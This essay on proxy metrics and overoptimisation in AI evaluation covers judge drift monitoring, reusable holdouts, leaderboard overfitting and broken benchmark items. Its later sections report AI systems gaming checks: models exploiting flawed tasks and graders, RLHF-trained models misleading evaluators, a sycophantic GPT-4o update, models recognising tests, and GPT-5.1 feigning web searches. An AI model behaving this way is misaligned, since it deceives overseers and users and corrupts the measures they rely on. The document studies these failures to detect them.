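The gain ratio is the change in the external score divided by the change in the internal score since the previous round. In round 3, the internal score had its largest increase, but the external score barely changed. In round 4, the internal score fell while the external score reached its highest value.

A correlation over the whole run hides this. It is 0.88 across all five rows, and it was 0.89 right after round 3, when the link had just failed. Both scores ended the run well above where they started, and that shared rise dominates the calculation. The gain ratio avoids the problem because it compares each round only with the one before.

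Much of the work in round 3 went into equation puzzles, the weakest domain on the internal test. The internal score for equations had been stuck at about 0.65, and some candidates raised it to as much as 0.82. Their overall internal scores reached 0.93 or 0.94, but their external scores stayed at 0.84 or 0.85. This could still have been bad luck on the leaderboard, so the opposite test was more informative. When the agents gave equation puzzles less weight, the internal score for equations fell but the external score did not. If weakness on equations had been limiting the external score, making the model worse at them should have lowered it.

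For round 4, the agents therefore looked for changes that might lower the internal score but raise the external one. They rebalanced the types of puzzle in the training data and used a reweighted internal score to choose among saved copies of the model.

### How much the Amazon run can support

Because the scores have only two decimals, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.25 to 1.5 in round 1, 0.33 to 3 in round 2, and 0 to 0.25 in round 3. Chance adds more uncertainty. Shi and colleagues say that by round 2, results varied so much between training runs that small internal gains couldn't be trusted. NVIDIA's *Lessons From the Leaderboard*, a recap of the competition, mentions that scores could change by a few points between repeated submissions.

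The steps of 0.01 in the external score therefore mean little, and round 4 may not have been a real improvement. The failure in round 3 is harder to explain by chance. At the round 1 ratio of 0.67, an internal gain of 0.09 would have raised the external score by 0.06, to 0.90, well above the leader. The test with less weight on equations is weaker evidence than it appears, because noise in the leaderboard could have hidden a small loss. Shi and colleagues don't report how far the internal score fell in that test.

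The agents had fixed rules to treat the leaderboard as authoritative and to watch the gap between the two scores. The search was therefore also optimising the external score to some extent, and some of the final 0.86 may come from lucky results that the search selected. NVIDIA used a private leaderboard for the final results, and one entrant fell from second on the public leaderboard to sixth on the private one.

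Shi and colleagues present the change of strategy as a discovery by the agents. That seems a little generous, since people had written the rule about watching the gap before the run began. They acknowledge that the run was a single campaign with one base model and one leaderboard. Four changes are also too few for a firm estimate of a relationship. Darmon and colleagues consider comparisons unreliable when they cover fewer than five periods or experiments.

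### A monitoring schedule

To spot a change like the one in round 3, a team needs fresh ground truth at regular intervals. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix collected it during a five-week test. A language model wrote short explanations of why a film or series might suit a viewer, and LLM judges decided which ones to show. When a judge rejected an explanation, the model received the reason and tried again, up to three times.

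Each week Netflix sampled about 300 explanations, and at least three people rated each one. The sample had fixed shares of explanations that passed on the first try, passed after revision, or never passed. It also favored newer titles, where drift was most likely. The revised explanations are a good place to look for overoptimisation, because the model rewrote them to satisfy the judge.

The support company could follow up 75 conversations a week. It might choose 25 at random, 25 from the top-scoring tenth, and 25 of new kinds, such as those with a new topic or style of answer. If it keeps these shares fixed, it can compare weeks directly. To estimate the average for all customers, it still has to reweight the cases, as with any stratified sample.

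In the company's original paired sample, follow-up scores averaged 15 points below the judge's scores and rose by about one point for each extra judge point. Its prediction for any conversation is therefore the judge's score minus 15. Here is what a month of follow-ups might look like:

| Follow-ups | Average judge's score | Predicted follow-up | Actual follow-up | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at random | 75 | 60 | 59 | −1 |
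| 100 from the top-scoring tenth | 92 | 77 | 68 | −9 |
| 100 from new kinds of conversation | 80 | 65 | 62 | −3 |

Follow-up results typically differ from their predictions by 17.5 points, so each average error has a margin of about 3.4 points. Only the error among the top scores is clearly real, and a random sample alone would have missed it. The company also needs to know the error in each group at the start, because if the relationship had always bent at high scores, the −9 would not be a change.

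The gain ratio needs more data than these errors do. Suppose a release raises the judge's average by 4 points, and the company has 300 random follow-ups from before the release and 300 from after. The change in the follow-up average has a margin of about 3.2 points, so the ratio has a margin of 0.8, which is too wide to tell a ratio of 1 from a ratio of 0.3. If the judge's average rises by 12 points over a quarter, the margin shrinks to 0.27, so the company should calculate the ratio over several releases. It should also leave a random tenth of customers on the quarter's starting version, so that a seasonal change in customers' questions affects both groups.

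Follow-ups take thirty days, so a second judge can provide an earlier warning. The company could build one with another developer's model and a marking guide by a different author, and use it only for monitoring. Suppose the first judge's average rises from 74 to 82 and the second's only from 74 to 75, although the two used to rise together. Some of the gain then probably comes from features that raise only the first judge's scores. If both averages rise, that is weaker evidence that the improvement is real, because judges from different model families can still follow the same leading guide or miss the same omission (Jarmak, 2026, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*).

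Someone should also read the sampled cases. Netflix's reviewers found comparisons between stand-up specials that shared surface labels but came from very different cultural contexts, and explanations that met every criterion but were still confusing. Kong and colleagues say such problems don't necessarily change the agreement figures.

### When a bad week should raise an alarm

Netflix scored the judge and each human rater against the raters' majority verdict, and raised an alarm if the judge's score fell more than two standard deviations below the raters' average. Suppose one measure is the share of bad explanations that each rejects. If three raters reject 94%, 90% and 80%, the alarm threshold is about 74%. If they reject 89%, 88% and 87%, it is 86%. A judge that rejects 80% would set off the alarm only in the second case.

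This allows for weeks when the cases are hard for everyone, but it also relaxes the standard when the raters are careless. With only three raters, the standard deviation is very uncertain. Each rater's vote also helps decide the majority verdict, which gives the raters an advantage over the judge. The judge stayed within the limits on every measure throughout the test, so the alarm has never been tried on a real failure.

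A control chart instead compares each week with the process's own past. The company plots the average prediction error every week and draws limits three standard errors above and below its usual value. With 75 follow-ups, the standard error is 17.5 / √75, or about 2 points, so the lower limit is 6 points below zero. If nothing has changed, the average falls below that limit about once in 740 weeks.

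Tighter limits would produce too many false alarms. If the company ran an ordinary test at the 5% level every week, it would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. But the chart's wide limits make it slow to detect a small, lasting decline. If outcomes settled 2 points below the predicted values, the chart would take 44 weeks on average to raise an alarm.

A cumulative sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, is better at this because it adds up the evidence from successive weeks. The company could use this rule:

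new total = old total + this week's shortfall − 1, or zero if that is negative

The shortfall is how far the average follow-up falls below its prediction. The company subtracts 1 point, half a standard error, from each shortfall before adding it to a running total, so that small random shortfalls don't build up. It investigates when the total exceeds 10 points.

| Week | Shortfall | Total |
|---|---|---|
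| 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 2 | 6 |
| 6 | 4 | 9 |
| 7 | 3 | 11 |

The alarm comes in week 7, although no single week comes near the 6-point limit. If the weekly averages are roughly normal, this rule takes about 10 weeks on average to catch a lasting 2-point decline and gives a false alarm about once in 930 weeks. The follow-up adds another month to the delay. Selecting high scorers does not by itself trigger the rule, because the predictions already allow for the error in a high score.

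The rule depends heavily on an accurate starting estimate. If the company estimated the usual 15-point gap from 300 pairs, that estimate has a standard error of about 1 point. A 1-point error in the wrong direction would cut the average time to a false alarm from 930 weeks to 38. The company should use a larger baseline sample or subtract more than 1 point each week.

### Confidence sequences

The 5% error rate of an ordinary test applies to a single test on a sample whose size the analyst fixed in advance. Testing again after every new case adds more chances of a false alarm, and with enough tests a false alarm becomes almost certain. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, simulated this by testing for changes in an LLM judge after each of up to 240 observations. In simulations where the judge had not changed, repeated ordinary tests gave a false alarm 75% of the time on one dataset and 67% on another.

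One solution treats the monitoring as a series of fair bets. Suppose customers used to have their problem solved in 70% of conversations, and the company wants to know whether that rate has fallen. It starts with an imaginary 1 dollar. After every follow-up it multiplies its money by 0.85 if the problem was solved and by 1.35 if not. If the rate is still 70%, the average multiplier is

0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 1.35 = 1

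so the company can't expect to make money. A theorem known as Ville's inequality implies that its chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20, however often it checks. If the company raises an alarm at 20 dollars, its lifetime risk of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%. If the true rate falls to 50%, the money grows by about 7% per follow-up on average, and an alarm takes roughly 44 follow-ups from a starting point of 1 dollar.

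A confidence sequence is the set of values that bets like these haven't yet ruled out. It looks like a confidence interval that the company updates after each case, but its guarantee is stronger. With a 95% confidence sequence, there is at least a 95% chance that the true value is inside the interval at every update.

That guarantee requires more data. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) estimates how often an LLM judge agrees with human votes on Chatbot Arena, where the true rate is about 62%. Its method needs about 870 human labels for an interval 10 points wide and about 1,970 for one 7 points wide. An ordinary interval, designed for a single look at the data, would need about 360 and 740 labels respectively. The strongest rival method needed about 1,100 labels for the 10-point interval, more than the new method.

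Li compared the betting method with a variant of the cumulative sum chart, setting the chart's threshold using simulations with no change. When Li replaced one Gemini model with another as the judge, the betting method detected the change in 97% of runs on one dataset and 83% on the other, while the chart detected it in 8% and 40%. These results come from one simulation design, and a chart can be tuned for smaller changes. A chart is probably enough for the company's routine checks, where a false alarm wastes an afternoon. A confidence sequence is a better basis for a decision such as stopping all releases.

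### Telling the causes apart

An alarm shows that the relationship between the score and the outcome has changed, but not why. Customers may be asking different questions, the judge may have changed, or the assistant may have learned to exploit the judge. The company can tell these causes apart if it keeps its old questions, its old answers and a working copy of the old assistant. In this table, an error is a difference between the experts' score for an answer and the score predicted from the judge's score using the original relationship.

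| Check | If the population changed | If the judge changed | If optimisation exploited the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current judge regrades old answers | Same scores as before | Different scores | Same scores as before |
| Old assistant answers new questions | New errors | New errors | No new errors |
| New assistant answers old questions | No new errors | New errors | New errors |
| Where errors gather | New topics or customers | Both versions of the assistant, from the date of the change | High scores, after releases or training |

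The direction of the errors matters too, because exploitation makes outcomes worse than the scores predict. If the new assistant's answers turn out better than predicted, the judge may be scoring a real improvement too low.

In the Amazon run, the competition's puzzles and scoring were fixed, and Shi and colleagues kept the evaluation code fixed too, so optimisation is the most likely cause of the errors. They appeared in candidates with record internal scores, which is where we would expect optimisation to produce them. This could happen without the agents finding a trick, because they may just have become better at the internal test's particular equation puzzles.

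The judge is the easiest cause to check. The company's judge always gives the same conversation the same score, so if its scores on a frozen set of 200 old conversations change, the judge must have changed. Suppose the judge's average score rises in a month from 74 to 80 on live conversations and from 73 to 77 on the frozen set. About 4 of the 6 points then come from the change in the judge. Regrading the 200 conversations costs about 31 cents at the prices Li gives for a strong judge, so the company can do it every week and again before acting on any alarm.

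Such changes can be substantial. The new Gemini judge raised average scores on eight of Li's nine criteria by 0.02 to 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale. When Li kept the original judge but told it to grade more strictly, the average for overall summary quality fell by 0.23. A team that watched only its dashboard could easily have mistaken that drop for a decline in the product.

Without a frozen set, other signs are ambiguous. Kong and colleagues treat a lasting fall in the share of explanations that pass on the first attempt as a sign that the writing model has got worse, but a stricter judge would produce the same fall.

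The frozen set has to be large enough, and the team has to regrade it often enough, to tell judge changes from product changes. Li simulated a monitor that checked for both at once, and made the judge suddenly harsher. With 50 frozen cases and one regraded for every 20 live cases, the monitor wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs on one dataset and 58 of 60 on the other. With 200 frozen cases and one regraded for every five live cases, it did so in 0 and 5 runs.

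Averages on the frozen set can also miss a change in how the judge ranks answers. On the verbosity criterion, the two Gemini judges differed by only 0.07 on average, but the correlation between their scores was 0.46. The company should compare individual scores as well. Human labels on the frozen set show which version of the judge is closer to people's judgements. The old answers may also lack a style that the new version treats differently, so the company should grade some current answers with both versions if it still has access to the old one.

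The ground truth can also drift. Staff who make the follow-up calls may become stricter, or a fault may delete some of the results. Having staff rescore a few old cases from their notes, without seeing the earlier scores, would reveal a change in strictness. Jarmak recommends recording the model and judge versions, task, retry history and sampling group with each pair of scores, so analysts can investigate these possibilities later.

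A shortfall can have several causes at once. Suppose 300 recent follow-ups average 8 points below their predictions, and the frozen set shows that a new judge version adds 4 points to every score, which explains half the shortfall. Another 300 follow-ups, from customers who still have the quarter's starting version, average 1 point below their predictions after the same correction. That version hasn't changed, so the 1 point probably comes from different customers or questions. The remaining 3 points are the company's estimate of the damage from optimisation, with a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 5.8.

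## Keeping the ground truth out of the optimiser's reach

Monitoring works only while the ground truth is not used to make the choices it is meant to check. Suppose the support company keeps 200 old questions as a holdout, which is data kept away from the optimiser and used only for checking, and experts can grade any version's answers to them. The company tries 50 sets of instructions on these questions and keeps the best. If every set would really solve 70% of problems, and chance decides which questions each one gets right, the 50 scores will scatter around 70% with a standard deviation of 3.2 points. The best set will score about 77% despite being no better than the others, so the holdout score will overstate its performance by about seven points.

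The company has turned its check into another proxy. A fresh set of questions would put the winner back at 70%.

### How each look leaks information

The problem gets worse when each choice depends on earlier results. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives a way to bound the effect. If everything a team has learned from the holdout could be written as k yes-or-no answers, those answers can lead it to at most 2ᵏ different versions. The chance that the final version looks misleadingly good is then at most 2ᵏ times the chance for a version fixed in advance.

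With 1,000 holdout cases, a version fixed in advance has at most a 2 in a billion chance of scoring ten points above its true rate. If the optimiser first receives ten yes-or-no answers from the holdout, that limit rises to 2 in a million. An exact score out of 1,000 carries as much information as about ten such answers, so after three exact scores the limit is above 1 and no longer provides any guarantee.

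Dwork and colleagues also ran a simulation in which reusing a holdout inflated the reported accuracy. They generated 20,000 records with 10,000 attributes each and labelled every record at random, so no method could predict the labels more than 50% of the time. Half the records were for training and half were the holdout. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, by more than a small minimum, and combined the 500 strongest into one classifier. Its accuracy on the same holdout was over 63%.

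About 500 of the 10,000 attributes pass both checks by luck, and their correlation with the holdout labels is typically only 0.015. Adding up 500 of them multiplies the false signal by 500 but the noise by only √500. The combined signal is therefore 0.015 × √500, or about 0.34 standard deviations, which is enough to get 63% of the holdout labels right.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues propose putting an algorithm between the team and the holdout. The team can do what it likes with its training data, but it can ask about the holdout only through this procedure:

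1. Compute the version's average score on the training data and on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, with some random noise added to it, return the training score.
3. If they differ by more, return the holdout score with a little noise, and take one unit from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, stop answering.

Suppose the company sets the threshold at four points. If a version scores 78% on the training questions and 76% on the holdout, the company receives the answer "78%" and learns only that the two scores roughly agree. If a version scores 78% and 69%, the company receives an answer near 69%, and its budget falls by one. The company therefore uses up its budget only when it has overfitted a version to quirks of the training questions.

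In the simulation, this procedure prevented the false 63%. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the attributes weakly informative, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

Dwork and colleagues also prove that the number of questions a team may ask can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided that few of them use up any of the budget. But for 100 questions, a budget of 10, errors below five points and 95% confidence, their theorem requires about 55 million holdout cases. They used looser settings in the simulation and say that the values in the proof aren't meant for direct use. A company with a few hundred expert reviews can still use the design, but the theorem's guarantee won't apply.

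### The Ladder

Machine learning competitions have the same problem. On Kaggle, which hosts such competitions, a public leaderboard shows participants' scores on one part of the test set during the contest, and scores on a private part decide the final ranking. This protects the final ranking, but participants can still overfit to the public leaderboard because they can check it repeatedly.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a leaderboard that reveals less. It compares each submission's error rate with the best one shown so far. If the new rate is lower by more than a fixed step, the leaderboard shows it, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise it repeats the old best. With a step of two percentage points, one team's submissions might go like this:

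| Submission | Actual error rate | Rate shown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30% |
| 2 | 29.0% | 30% |
| 3 | 27.5% | 28% |
| 4 | 26.5% | 28% |
| 5 | 25.5% | 26% |

The team can't find out whether its second submission was slightly better or worse than its first, so it can't build on small lucky differences. The shown rate can also change only about 50 times, however many submissions the team makes.

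Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's worst error grows with the cube root of the logarithm of the number of submissions. On an ordinary leaderboard, a determined participant can make the error grow with the square root of the number of submissions. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the Ladder's worst error by about 1.3 and the ordinary leaderboard's by 10.

Choosing the step in advance is awkward, so the paper also offers a version that sets its own. It shows a new score only if the improvement is larger than one standard error of the difference between the two submissions, measured on the same cases. In a test of this version, a simulated participant submitted random guesses and used the feedback to combine them. The ordinary leaderboard soon showed scores that implied real skill, while the Ladder's scores stayed within the error expected from chance.

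They then replayed 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle contest on photo quality. The Ladder's rankings were nearly the same as Kaggle's, and the few changes in the top ten were not statistically significant. This suggests that the Ladder does little harm to honest participants. It doesn't show that they needed the Ladder, because little overfitting had occurred in that contest.

The Ladder is weaker in the conditions a small company faces. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes a flaw that lets participants overfit it severely when the sample is small. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. If five of the company's teams each get their own Ladder on the same 200 questions and share their results, they are in effect one participant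 with five accounts.

### What happened on ImageNet and Kaggle

The best-known attempt to measure how much the problems these results describe occur in practice used the new ImageNet test set, which Koyejo cites to show that scores can misstate how well systems perform but still rank them correctly. Researchers had tuned their systems on the original images for almost a decade, so the old scores could easily have become inflated.

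Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected 10,000 new images from the same website and the same period, and had the same kind of paid workers check them under the original instructions. They did something similar for CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller images. Besides the drop of 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet, they found one of 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. They divide such a drop into three parts:

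- **Chance.** With 10,000 images, this can explain about one point.
- **Adaptation.** The systems may have come to fit the particular images in the old test set.
- **A change in the images.** The new ones may be harder despite the care taken to match them.

A single system's score can't separate the last two, but a decade of systems can. Later systems had gone through more rounds of tuning on the old images. If adaptation had caused the drop, their extra gains would have shrunk or vanished on the new ones. The opposite happened. On ImageNet the results fit the line

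new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

so each point gained on the old test came with 1.11 points on the new one (95% interval 1.07 to 1.19). On CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69. Recht and colleagues could also recover the old ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by using only the easiest of the new images. They conclude that difficulty, not adaptation, explains most of the drop.

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) cites the same paper as the classical result that ranks fall under a modest shift in the data, but the cited paper describes the order as almost exactly preserved. The system in first place dropped to third and the one in fourth rose to first, but both had a new accuracy of 72.2%. The order was stable partly because the systems differed widely in accuracy, with old accuracies from 35% to 83% among those the cited paper lists in detail.

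Two image collections might be special cases, so *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Kaggle splits most test sets at random, so a lasting gap between the two scores measures adaptation fairly directly.

In 33 of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, a line through all the submissions ran close to the diagonal, where public and private scores are equal. The exception had a split that wasn't properly random. Among the top 10% of submissions, where adaptation should be strongest, two more competitions had unusually large gaps between public and private scores. One had only 90 public test cases, and the other had about 4,000, but these came from only seven people's brain recordings. In the remaining competitions, the gaps for top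 submissions were typically below one percentage point.

Roelofs and colleagues did find traces of adaptation. They calculated how often chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one observed. In the four most popular competitions, surprisingly large gaps were most common among the top submissions, less common among submissions in general, and least common among teams' first submissions, which is the order adaptation would produce. But they treated submissions as independent, although many use the same software, and with 200,000 test cases even a trivial gap is statistically significant.

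Individual teams can still hurt their final results by tuning to the public score. In a 2014 contest to detect Higgs bosons in simulated physics data, the team at the top of the public leaderboard finished eighth. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that the team had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), which covers fifteen years of contests, finds that public and private scores generally move in parallel, though with considerable variation.

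Blum and Hardt suggest that holdouts work much better in practice than in theory because people who use one only to check whether their latest version clearly beats the previous best are following the Ladder without knowing it. The size of the holdout also matters. The public test sets in those four competitions had between 3,171 and about 530,000 cases, while the support company has 200. An automated search can also make more comparisons in a night than a Kaggle team makes in a contest. The ImageNet and Kaggle results are therefore more reassuring for the company when its holdout is large and it makes few choices based on it.

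### Thirteen teams

A recent competition for AI agents seems to suggest the opposite. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) analyses the contest, in which agents handled maintenance tasks for industrial equipment such as chillers. Participants could change how the system made plans in the planning track and how it carried them out in the execution track. Each team's best public submission was then tested on a hidden set of tasks.

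The contest had 149 registered teams, but far fewer produced working entries. The rank correlation between public and hidden scores was 0.69 across 20 teams in planning and −0.13 across 13 teams in execution. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues conclude that public execution scores did not predict hidden performance.

Thirteen teams are too few to establish that. The 95% interval for the execution correlation runs from about −0.64 to 0.45, so the public leaderboard could still be moderately useful. *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, a later paper that shares an author with the first, treats the result as only suggestive. The same Fisher calculation gives an interval of roughly 0.36 to 0.87 for the planning correlation. The organisers would have needed about 29 teams to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true correlation of 0.5 from zero.

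The scores were also coarse. Each phase had 11 scenarios, so one scenario was worth nine points, and the 13 execution teams had only five different public scores. If the scenarios were equally hard, luck alone would give a team's score a standard deviation of about 15 points. If the teams' real abilities had a standard deviation of 10 points, the reliability of a score would be 100 / (100 + 225), or 0.31. Public and hidden scores would then correlate at only about 0.31, even if no team had overfitted.

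The hidden scenarios came from kinds of equipment that the public ones didn't include, so a low correlation could come from overfitting, the new equipment or noise, and this contest can't distinguish between them. The average planning score fell by 11.3 points in the hidden phase, which could have the same mix of causes. A second hidden set with the original kinds of equipment would have helped, because new equipment couldn't explain a shortfall there.

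### Faulty test items

A holdout can also be wrong from the start. OpenAI found this in two 2026 audits of the coding benchmarks that developers had relied on most. This is a separate problem from overoptimisation and needs different remedies.

SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark whose passing patches METR gave to maintainers, had already been carefully checked. *SWE-bench Verified*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes how 93 software developers screened the problems, with three reviewing each one. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5–10% of the problems contained errors, and it now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

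OpenAI published its audit of the coding benchmark in February 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. These flawed problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training.

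These two faults push scores in opposite directions. A test that requires an unstated detail rejects good work and lowers every model's score. Training on the solution makes a model look better than it is, even if nobody has used the benchmark's score to select anything. An audit of only the problems that models fail will find tests that require unstated details much more often than it finds tests that are too lenient. If a team deletes only the problems that such an audit catches, all scores go up and the lenient tests remain.

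OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by researchers judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while software engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). Some tests required details that were missing from the instructions, and others let incomplete solutions pass. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

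The true share of broken tasks could be higher, since the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag had no such review. But even if only 30% are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score 70%, so at least ten points of the 80.3% pass rate must come from tasks that OpenAI considers broken. Some of those passes are probably incomplete solutions that passed because the tests were weak. Others may come from models that guessed an unstated requirement or remembered it from training.

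Early on, a developer can raise its score on a programming benchmark by making its model better at programming. Once the model solves nearly all the sound tasks, further gains have to come from the broken ones, so selecting on the score favors models that have learned the benchmark's mistakes. Removing the broken tasks, ideally by rules set before anyone sees which models would gain, corrects the benchmark but doesn't undo the selection that has already happened.

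Scoring formulas need the same inspection. In the agent competition, the organisers gave 10% of the weight to a measure of similarity in meaning, but left it on a scale from 0 to 1 while the other parts ran from 0 to 100, so it counted for almost nothing. On the 0 to 100 scale, it would have swapped first and second place.

### When the system cheats on the check

A capable agent may also attack the check directly, for instance by satisfying the grader without doing the task. Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, calls the evaluator the component most exposed to gaming, because the system optimises it directly. The usual defence is to run the grader where the agent can't reach it. The organisers of the agent competition ran the agent and the grader in separate containers (sealed-off software environments) and kept the answers secret.

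If a model cheats despite being separated from the ground truth, the analyst still has to decide how to score that attempt. Suppose a model makes ten attempts, solves four honestly, fails four and cheats on two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 50% if the analyst excludes those two attempts.

On hard tasks, the choice of how to score cheating can matter far more than that. In June 2026 METR published time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that often exploited flaws in the tasks. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the attempts that involved cheating. METR doesn't consider any of the three robust, and it had warned a month earlier that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

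Counting a cheated attempt as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes that it could have. If most cheating happens on tasks beyond the model's ability, the lower figure, which counts cheating as failure, is closer to the truth. It is also the relevant figure for someone deciding whether to trust the model with real work, because a cheated task is still undone. A team should choose its counting rule before running the test. It should also publish the cheating rate next to the score, because a single number would hide a twenty-four-fold difference.

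### Audit tests in schools

Education researchers have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. When a state rewards schools for higher scores, teachers spend more time on the topics and question formats that the test uses. Scores can then rise much faster than knowledge. To measure the gap, researchers compare these gains with gains on an audit test, which covers similar material but has no consequences for the school, so nobody teaches to it.

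In the 1990s Kentucky paid bonuses to schools that improved on its state test and threatened those that declined with sanctions. Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron of the research institute RAND compared its results with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that samples pupils in every participating state. In *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (1998), they express gains in mathematics from 1992 to 1996 in standard deviations:

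| Grade | State test | NAEP | NAEP gain / state gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Eighth | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.25 |

Only about a quarter of the gain showed up on the audit test. NAEP scores rose by similar amounts across the country, so Kentucky's program may have contributed little even to that quarter. In fourth-grade reading, the state score rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation in two years, while the NAEP score didn't improve.

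Some of the gap could have causes other than score inflation. Pupils have little reason to try hard on NAEP, but if that was equally true in both years, it doesn't affect the change in scores. Differences in content are harder to rule out, because pupils may have learned things that only the state test covered. But Kentucky had modelled parts of its test on NAEP, so content is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Even if it did, a gain that disappears on a different test wouldn't support the claim that pupils became better at mathematics in general.

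The support company could easily use the same method. It could choose a measure that no team sees during development, such as the share of promised refunds that arrive, and compare its quarterly gain with the judge's. The Amazon agents' ratio of leaderboard gain to internal gain was a similar comparison, but their search also used the leaderboard. An audit measure stays useful only while nobody's choices depend on it, so if the company starts paying bonuses for refunds that arrive, it will need a different one.

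### When people are the ground truth

Many teams treat human approval as the final check, even though training on it can teach a model to mislead people.

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people approve of. Evaluators had three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer from the model, either before or after this training, was correct. The tasks were programming problems and questions about long passages, for which the researchers knew the right answers.

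Training made evaluators more likely to approve the answers but didn't make the answers more accurate. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. The trained models argued more persuasively for wrong answers and wrote programs whose mistakes were harder to spot, although nobody had told them to mislead anyone.

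The models were much weaker than current ones, and the evaluators had little time, so the percentages don't apply to today's systems. But the same mechanism soon appeared in a product. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The automatic tests and an A/B test with a small group of users looked good, and OpenAI gave them more weight than the concerns of some expert testers, who had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off.

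The A/B test was properly randomised, but it still failed because it measured whether people liked the answers. The support company would run the same risk if it replaced its follow-ups with a satisfaction rating at the end of each conversation. Giving evaluators more time and letting them run the code or look up the account would help. Checking a random sample of approved answers against account records would also help, because a persuasive answer can't change those records.

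### Systems that recognise a test

Even a secret, sound check can mislead if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 conversations from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for guessing.

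A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. But if it follows rules more carefully in conversations that look artificial, its score overstates how carefully it will follow them with customers. Collecting more artificial conversations would make the estimate more precise without correcting this bias.

One response is to build tests from real usage. OpenAI's *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (2025) describes a method for this. The researchers take past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, delete the final answer, and have a new model write its own. The new model then gets the kind of request it will get after release, with few signs that it is being tested. The method revealed that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The researchers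 traced this to a training reward for using the web tool, which was a proxy for doing research.

Replayed conversations have weaknesses too. The users' earlier messages were replies to an older model, so users might have written something different to the new one. Tasks that involve tools are harder to replay, because the new model may take an action whose result nobody recorded, and a simulated result can reveal to the model that it is being tested. If developers then train on the same conversations, they are again reusing a holdout.

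The support company's thirty-day follow-ups avoid the recognition problem because the company draws the sample after the conversations have ended. While the assistant is answering, nothing distinguishes the conversations that staff will check from the rest.

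## Deciding what to do when the proxy fails

Suppose the company's protected follow-ups show that the judge's scores no longer track the outcome. The next step depends on the kind of error. If the judge scores every answer 15 points too high, the company can subtract 15, but if the judge ranks answers in the wrong order, no arithmetic on the scores will correct it.

### Matching the remedy to the fault

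Darmon and colleagues built Meta's software around a map from faults to remedies. In the support company's terms, it looks like this:

| What the check finds | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The followed-up customers differ from customers in general | Reweight the sample |
| Scores are too high or too low by a constant | Subtract the constant |
| Predicted probabilities don't match actual rates | Recalibrate |
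| The judge's monthly average is biased | Prediction-powered inference |
| Changes in the score overstate changes in the outcome by a steady ratio | Convert them with a line fitted to past experiments |
| The relationship varies between experiments | Widen the interval |
| The score puts cases in the wrong order | Build a new proxy |
| No bias | Leave the score alone |

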